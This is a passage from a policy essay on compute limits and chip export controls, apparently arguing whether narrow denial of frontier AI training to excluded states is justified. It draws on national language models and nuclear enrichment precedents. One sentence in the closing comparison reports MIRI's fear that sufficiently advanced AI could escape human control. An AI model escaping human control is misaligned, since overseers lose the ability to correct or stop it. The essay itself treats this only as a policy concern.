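*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, treats continued pre-training of older models as post-training, so Latam-GPT would exceed the post-training limit by about a quarter. Florez compares the project with training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, which he estimates would take 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $1.2 million. Inspectors could approve that run because it would be under the limit for new models. The draft would therefore ban the $360,000 Latam-GPT project but permit one that uses nearly seven times as much computing and would probably produce a weaker model, since it would learn from far less text.

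The lower limit has a rationale, since Llama 3.1 70B was already trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the limit applies equally to modifications that teach a model regional history and those that teach it to hack.

Latam-GPT's developers could have stayed under the limit by dropping about a fifth of their text or by choosing a model that uses fewer parameters at a time. With 12 billion active parameters, as in the larger SEA-LION, training on 300 billion tokens would take only 2 × 10²² FLOP. The body that runs the agreement could also exempt national-language models, though the United States or China could veto the exemption. These options make the limit tolerable for many projects, but a language with an inefficient tokenizer has less room. If the same text takes five times as many tokens, the limit allows only a fifth as much text.

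If a ministry trained a model at home to keep medical records private, the draft's inspections of projects between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would work against that aim. Inspectors could not take copies away, but two foreign governments would still have supervised access to the records. The draft also counts tokenizer methods among the techniques of frontier development, so a new way of tokenizing Khmer might need approval too.

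*A Narrow Path* is more lenient on size, but it would require a licence for modifications that add capability. Raising a Tamil score from 22 to 56 adds capability, so even a small language project might need a licence unless regulators defined "capability" to mean dangerous capabilities.

### Chip rules that stop small runs

A project can satisfy every limit on run size and still be unable to get hardware. Both SEA-LION runs are below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts requiring approval, but they used 32 H200s, well above the draft's 16-H100 limit for clusters outside monitored facilities. That limit also applies to memory, so even ten H200s would exceed it. A single eight-chip server would be within the limit, so a hospital could still fine-tune a model on its own premises.

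The US rule of November 2026 has a similar effect without a treaty. It covers advanced chips sent to Singapore for any use, so a supplier would need a licence to sell AI Singapore 32 more H200s, even though the larger SEA-LION run used about 1/4,000 of 10²⁵ FLOP. AI Singapore could rent chips from an American cloud company instead. A Cambodian university would find it harder to buy such chips, and could rent them abroad only if an operator accepted it as a customer.

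Larger projects would also run into the limit on rented computing. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the main training run for Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on GH200s, whose GPUs are comparable to H100s. At a limit of 758 H100s, a developer from an embargoed country would need nearly 11 months to match that run at the same efficiency. Swiss researchers estimate that they could repeat it in 90 days on their public supercomputer. An 11-month run is possible, but the base model would be close to a year out of date before anyone used it.

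DeepSeek could lawfully buy H800s until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. A Chinese company that wanted to build a similar model today could not lawfully buy the same chips without a licence, whether it meant to compete with frontier models or to serve speakers of a minority language.

Low limits on run size also lead to chip rules because inspectors could not enforce the limits without them. One hundred H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10²³ operations in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that such a cluster fits in a 12-metre container, with no cooling equipment that would reveal it from outside. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide with at least that much power. To find forbidden post-training in these data centres, governments would have to track small groups of chips in universities and ordinary companies. A limit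 of 10²⁵ FLOP would be easier to police, since a developer with 100 chips would need about eight years to reach it.

### Whether national models are worth building

Many national models fall behind newer general ones within months. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an independent test by the language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo, compared Latam-GPT with its own base model and two newer models less than half its size. The first two tests in the table cover academic subjects and school mathematics in Spanish. The third, CHOCLO, covers Latin American food, nature, traditions and public figures.

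| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU-ProX) | 45.8% | 61.5% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 78.8% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| Latin American knowledge (CHOCLO) | 39.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% | 27.1% |

Extra training lowered Latam-GPT's score on academic subjects by almost 16 points and raised its score on CHOCLO, a test of local knowledge, by 2. Florez reports a similar drop during development, from 73% to 63% on another general test. Llama, the model Latam-GPT was adapted from, already led Gemma by more than 6 points on CHOCLO, so the added regional text accounts for less than a quarter of Latam-GPT's lead over Gemma. Araujo, however, credits that text with Latam-GPT's lead on the test. The Latin American project that built Latam-GPT also created CHOCLO, and an AI model marked the answers.

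General models can close language gaps without a national programme. *SEA-HELM* (2025), the paper that introduced the Southeast Asian benchmark, reports a Tamil score of 12.4 for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 57.6 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, which is only slightly larger and was released about two months later. A team that needed a model with better Tamil might have gained more by waiting for Gemma 2 than by spending those months improving Llama 3.

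There is little evidence on adoption. In May 2025 the investor Deedy Das noted that Sarvam-M, an Indian-language model built on one of Mistral's, had only 23 downloads two days after its release. Two days is too short to judge a model, and customers could also use it through Sarvam's own service. Still, the figure shows that a national model is not guaranteed users. T-Bank and Yandex are in a stronger position in Russia because they can put their models into products that people already use.

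Araujo suggests that Latin America might benefit more from collecting data than from training models. A country could publish well-chosen local text for every developer to use, or let a general model look up facts in it when answering. This is good advice for Spanish, which general models already handle well, and for countries that can buy those models freely. An excluded state cannot assume that foreign developers will use its data or sell it the resulting models. Looking up facts also helps little in Burmese, where Nemotron's original score was barely better than guessing.

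AI Singapore changed SEA-LION's base model as better ones appeared, but it could keep its data, tests and staff. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists earlier versions built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the latest uses Nemotron. Computing for the newest version cost $17,000, so repeating the work every year is affordable if the chips are available.

Training from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning, and engineers learn more from it. The Apertus engineers traced crashes to a fault in the Linux operating system, worked around a bug in Nvidia's software and moved data off storage that was too slow. They learned to keep 4,096 chips working together at about 80% of ideal efficiency. These skills are useful to a country that wants to run its own AI services, regardless of how Apertus ranks on benchmarks. They are also much of what a frontier developer needs, so a supplier that wants to prevent frontier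 training has more reason to worry about a project like Apertus than about one like SEA-LION.

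## Whether a narrower denial is easier to justify

A limit meant for frontier developers can still harm a university or a national language project. Supporters of narrow denial accept this harm because a broad embargo would do far more. Their fifth premise, that narrowness makes denial easier to justify, is true in the sense that a smaller harm needs a weaker reason. But a denial can be so narrow that it prevents nothing, and then even a small harm is hard to defend.

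### Conditions for a justified denial

This premise rests on the principle lawyers call proportionality. A restriction is easier to justify when it serves a serious aim, is needed for that aim, and burdens the restricted party no more than necessary. Each condition depends on earlier premises of the argument.

| Condition | Premises it relies on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious aim | The danger comes from frontier training | Most of the danger comes from using existing models |
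| Need | A rule can single out frontier training, and the danger comes from it | The state gets the same ability another way, or a milder measure works as well |
| No more cost than necessary | Ordinary use fits within what is left, and other channels are adequate | Hospitals and firms lose computing that the aim did not require them to lose |

Narrowing a denial reduces its cost but can weaken the case for it. Suppose a full chip embargo would delay a dangerous model by two years and cost the excluded country $20 billion, while a limit on frontier training would delay it by three months and cost $1 billion. The narrow limit is cheaper, even per month of delay. But if defenders need six months to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit, the excluded country pays $1 billion for a delay too short to help much.

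Smuggling weakens the case for need in a similar way. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up. At the price in MIRI's draft agreement, that sum would buy about 5,000 H100s, nearly seven times as many as a Chinese company can now rent from one foreign data centre without a licence.

A supplier can also undermine its own claim that a denial serves a serious aim. The US government did this in 2025 when it agreed to license exports of the H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, because taking a share of the revenue does not reduce any danger the chip poses.

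The need for denial may also be temporary. If the monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe became secure enough, a supplier would need a new justification for refusing to sell chips.

### Enrichment and reactor fuel

The closest precedent comes from nuclear trade. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3–5% for power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can also be used in weapons, from spent fuel. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant, much as the health ministry can run its chatbot on a model someone else trained.

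Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article VI commits all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament.

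The treaty does not mention enrichment. The restrictions on it come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which exporting countries formed after India's nuclear test of 1974. According to *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011), for decades before the group tightened its guidelines, they only urged "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. After a smuggling ring turned out to have supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, President George W. Bush proposed a ban on sales to any country that did not already have the technology. Almost every other member objected, and in 2008 the United States accepted a list of criteria for such sales instead.

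The members agreed on the list in June 2011. A later text of the guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), says that a buyer must at least:

- belong to the NPT and comply with it fully;
- have no serious breach of its inspection agreement under consideration by the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites;
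- follow the group's guidelines and run effective export controls of its own;
- promise the supplier peaceful use, permanent inspections and limits on resale;
- protect the plant to an agreed standard;
- observe international safety standards.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) justified the criteria as limiting sales to countries that kept their non-proliferation commitments. Under that justification, whether a country can buy depends on its own conduct. The US rule on rented computing, by contrast, covers a Cambodian or Zimbabwean company because of an arms embargo that is unrelated to how anyone there uses AI.

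In practice, nuclear suppliers have been much stricter than the criteria suggest. Hibbs reports that since 1978 members have hardly ever sold this technology willingly, and when they have, it was mostly to states that already had it. The guidelines also let suppliers consider "any relevant factors" and add their own conditions. After Turkey objected, the group deleted a draft passage that told suppliers to judge whether a buyer had a credible reason to want enrichment. Hibbs thinks the deletion changed nothing of substance, because more general wording left suppliers with the same discretion.

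Suppliers offer fuel as the substitute. Under the guidelines, they should help buyers obtain it, and the IAEA owns an emergency reserve in Kazakhstan of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor. Supporters hoped that reliable supply would discourage countries from building their own enrichment plants, according to Fox News' *Uranium reserve that could discourage weapons proliferation to be established in Kazakhstan*.

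A country can draw on the reserve if exceptional circumstances have interrupted a power station's fuel supply and the country cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of nuclear material there, and its board must have no open questions about the country's inspections. The country pays the full cost of restocking and may not enrich the fuel further without permission. It does not have to give up enrichment, since the IAEA says the reserve leaves members' rights to their own fuel plants unchanged.

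The bank opened in December 2019. The site's operator later said that no country had asked for any of the fuel, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That may only show that the commercial market works well.

### Why Iran has refused the exchange

Iran argues that being supplied with nuclear fuel does not replace the right to make it. In October 2026 its ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, said that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers the whole fuel cycle and that no state can rewrite the treaty alone (Mehr News Agency's *No single nation can unilaterally rewrite NPT*). In April a foreign ministry spokesman had said that such rights were not a favour from other nations (National Herald's *Iran rejects nuclear enrichment compromise, criticises US role in Hormuz*).

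The United States has offered Iran almost exactly the exchange that narrow AI denial assumes. According to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*, American envoy Steve Witkoff said that before the 2026 war the United States offered to pay for Iran's nuclear fuel if Iran stopped enriching uranium for ten years, and that Iran refused.

One explanation is distrust. Hibbs notes that Iran had long claimed to have developed enrichment because suppliers systematically denied it technology and fuel. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in an agreement with the major powers, and the United States withdrew three years later. The fuel bank would have offered Iran little protection, because a country cannot use it while the IAEA's board has open questions about inspections there, as the board did about Iran for much of this period.

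The other explanation is that Iran wanted the option of a weapon. Hindustan Times' *Iran's nuclear program under scrutiny as foreign minister affirms no current enrichment* reports that Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and that Western governments and the IAEA believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, says the 60% material had no credible civilian purpose. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the international agencies in Vienna, replied that Iran has an "inalienable right" to its nuclear programme (Mehr News Agency's *Russia dismisses US’s call for Iran to abandon nuke program*).

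Both explanations could be true at once, so the refusal does not prove bad intentions. A government that turned down hosted AI models and insisted on training its own might likewise fear being cut off, or want an ability the supplier considers dangerous. Countries that nobody accused of seeking weapons also opposed parts of the nuclear rules. Some members of the suppliers' group worried that the new terms would stop them from developing fuel technology later. Developing countries outside the group complained that it contradicted Article IV.

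### Where the comparison breaks down

The table sets the main nuclear arrangements beside their closest counterparts in AI.

| Nuclear arrangement | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers withhold enrichment plants | Suppliers withhold frontier training clusters | The cluster can also run models |
| Reactors run on imported fuel | Services run on hosted or downloaded models | Fuel runs out, a provider can stop a hosted model at once, and a downloaded model lasts indefinitely |
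| The buyer promises not to enrich above 20% | The buyer promises not to train above a limit in FLOP | Inspectors can measure enrichment in a sample, but cannot read training compute off a finished model |
| The buyer runs an enrichment plant without learning how to copy it | The customer fine-tunes a hosted model without receiving its weights | The customer never has the model on its own machines |
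| The IAEA keeps a fuel reserve | No counterpart exists | An excluded state has no supplier of last resort |

What matters most is that AI training and ordinary AI use share the same hardware. Withholding chips directly reduces ordinary use, because a country without them cannot run a large AI service within its borders, even if it has downloaded an excellent model. By contrast, suppliers can withhold uranium enrichment technology, such as centrifuges, without reducing anyone's electricity, because a country without it can still generate as much as its reactors allow.

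Nuclear fuel is also partway to weapons material. By the usual measure of enrichment effort, uranium at 4% has already received about three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons-grade 90%. The IAEA forbids further enrichment of its fuel partly for this reason, and a country without centrifuges could not enrich it further anyway. An open-weight model has likewise received most of its training before anyone downloads it, but the chips a country needs to run the model can also train it further.

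The AI restrictions also lack a bargain like the NPT. Nearly all countries joined that treaty and accepted its unequal terms in exchange for promises about energy and disarmament, but the states under US chip controls have made no such agreement. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would come closer, since any country could regain access by meeting agreed safeguards, but no government has adopted it. His plan would still need to guarantee ordinary users a supply of computing or models.

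### What exclusion from frontier development costs

Frontier training is an industry as well as a possible danger. A country barred from building a company like Anthropic loses any chance of similar sales, taxes and exports. It also loses the chance to gain experience, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that competing at the frontier takes know-how accumulated in the leading laboratories, "which money alone does not buy". Engineers who want to do such work may emigrate, taking skills that hospitals and banks at home could have used.

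Most countries would lose little from a restriction on frontier training, because they had little prospect of competing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a count in which the fifty top-ranked models all came from the United States and China. They expect a frontier training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They think a country starting from almost nothing would get more security from spending tens or hundreds of millions on running models, testing them and training staff. They also cite analysts who think most of AI's economic value comes from running models rather than training them. Even developers that earn revenue can lose money, as several Chinese developers have.

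The loss to China is immediate because it already has frontier developers with customers abroad. A country such as the United Arab Emirates, which has money, energy and its own family of models, could reasonably hope to have such developers too. The burden is therefore much narrower for Cambodia than for China.

Gomes also objects that cheap access to finished models does not give a country the capacity to train models or align them with its own institutions. Mid-scale training addresses much, but not all, of this objection. A country that adapts foreign models can train them on a language and local facts, but it still depends on foreign developers for the models' underlying abilities and for many choices about how they behave.

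The harm to an excluded state also depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose the state is always six months behind. If AI systems speed up AI research and progress becomes three times as fast as it is today, that delay equals a year and a half of progress at today's speed. At ten times the speed, it equals five years, and a software company or an army that far behind could not compete.

A six-month lag could shrink or grow. Faster AI could shorten it by helping followers copy published methods sooner, if copying is mostly what takes them time. But if followers mostly need computing for experiments, a chip shortage would lengthen the lag, because a supplier with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many automated researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state locked out for months or years during rapid growth would suffer "real harm", even if the restriction eventually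 failed.

Under the same conditions, the supplier would have stronger reasons for denial, since a rival with self-accelerating research might soon overtake it. But the supplier could no longer call the denial modest, because frontier training, though still one activity among many, would determine which countries led in most of the others.

### Control over the line

Excluded states also have to trust that suppliers won't add restrictions later, as happened to India. In 2008 the NSG exempted India from most of its trade restrictions, although India had never joined the NPT. Sales of enrichment technology remained subject to separate rules, and the group warned India that it planned to tighten them. Three years later it made NPT membership a requirement for those sales, which Hibbs says left India ineligible. Indian media accused the group of breaking its promise. Hibbs rejects the accusation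 because India had been warned, but India still had no say in the decision.

The United States has changed its chip restrictions quickly. DeepSeek's H800s were legal to buy for less than a year, and the 2025 low-volume exception disappeared in 2026. In June 2026 the government cut off foreign customers' access to two hosted models without notice. A supplier can also attach conditions unrelated to training. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one condition of American support for its AI campus.

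Suppliers reply that they cannot promise to keep the training limit fixed, because better algorithms would soon make it too high. This is a good reason to revise the limit, but not to let officials revise it without consultation or withdraw services from people who never came close to it.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states seek published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Published criteria and remedies would also help excluded states, but exemptions for allies would not. Such exemptions might even make selective denial easier to sustain, because it would no longer affect the allied customers most likely to persuade the supplier to relax it.

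Another option is to take the decision away from the supplier. Gomes describes proposed security hardware for AI chips that would enforce rules set by a group of states, and an agreed number of those states would have to consent to any change. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The hard part would be political, because an American government would have to let other countries help decide how American chips may be used.

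### The same limit for everyone or only for some

Suppose governments choose a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run, which would spare all the national language projects described earlier. They could apply it to every state or only to excluded states. In the example below, invented scores show how good a model each side's firms could use after three years. The example assumes that better algorithms raise the best model within the limit to 110, while suppliers who ignore the limit reach 150.

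| Policy | Firms in supplier states | Firms in excluded states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on all states | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Limit on excluded states, which can still use foreign open models | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Limit on excluded states, which cannot use newer foreign models | 150 | 110 | 40 |

The health ministry cares mostly about its own score. Compared with a universal limit, it does better under selective denial if it can use foreign open models, and no worse if it cannot. A software exporter cares about the gap between its score and its competitors' scores, so it does worse under either form of selective denial. A universal limit is therefore fairer to competitors, but patients in the excluded state may get better answers under selective denial.

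That result assumes the ministry has enough chips. Under a universal limit with inspections, suppliers could sell chips to any country that let inspectors in. Under selective denial, a state that hasn't agreed to any limits is unlikely to allow inspections, so suppliers have to withhold chips from it. The ministry might then be allowed to run a better model but have too few chips to serve ten million people.

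The two policies compare as follows on each condition.

| Condition | Limit on all states | Limit on excluded states only |
|---|---|---|
| Serious aim | Reduces the danger from every developer, including accidents in supplier states | Reduces only the danger from excluded states |
| Need | No new models above the limit exist to steal or copy, but rivals must agree and accept inspections | Suppliers can act alone, but their own larger models can leak or train others through distillation |
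| No more cost than necessary | Everyone gives up better models, while inspected countries can keep buying chips | Excluded states lose a frontier industry and probably chips, while suppliers lose some sales |

The better policy depends on which danger the supplier wants to prevent. MIRI fears that any sufficiently advanced AI could escape human control, whoever trains it. Selective denial hardly addresses that fear, because the suppliers would keep building the models that MIRI considers most dangerous. BIS worries about what companies from embargoed countries might do with advanced models. A selective limit addresses that worry much better, whereas a universal limit would force American companies to stop work that BIS does not consider a threat.

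Fairness also affects whether a limit stays narrow. A needlessly low threshold harms a government that obeys its own limit, because it stops that government's companies too. The same mistake does much less harm to a government that limits only others. Its chipmakers lose sales, which gives them a reason to object, but its AI developers gain from having weaker competitors. A universal limit would not be perfectly equal, since the leaders would keep their existing models, their experience and, in MIRI's draft, a veto over changes to the rules.

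Defenders of selective denial can answer that refusing to sell is different from forbidding, since nobody is entitled to American chips and the excluded state remains free to make its own. This reply is fair where the supplier only declines a sale. It is weaker when the United States controls what a Dutch data centre does with chips it already owns, or warns other countries that using Huawei's chips may break American law. Those measures also restrict willing sellers and buyers elsewhere.

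Scher and Thiergart describe how selective denial could lead the supplier to restrain itself. If export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, they write, the US government could regulate frontier development at home without fearing that someone else would overtake it, at least in the short term. Export controls would also concentrate AI computing in fewer countries, so a later treaty would need fewer governments to join.

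The argument depends on the supplier using its lead to slow down, and the excluded states could not make it do so. Article VI of the NPT contains a similar promise, and the treaty's parties still dispute whether the nuclear powers have kept it. *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that Iran's mission to the UN accused the United States of failing to honour its disarmament obligations for 56 years. To make its promise about AI more believable to excluded states, a supplier could first put the limit into its own law, then deny chips only to countries that refused to adopt the same limit.
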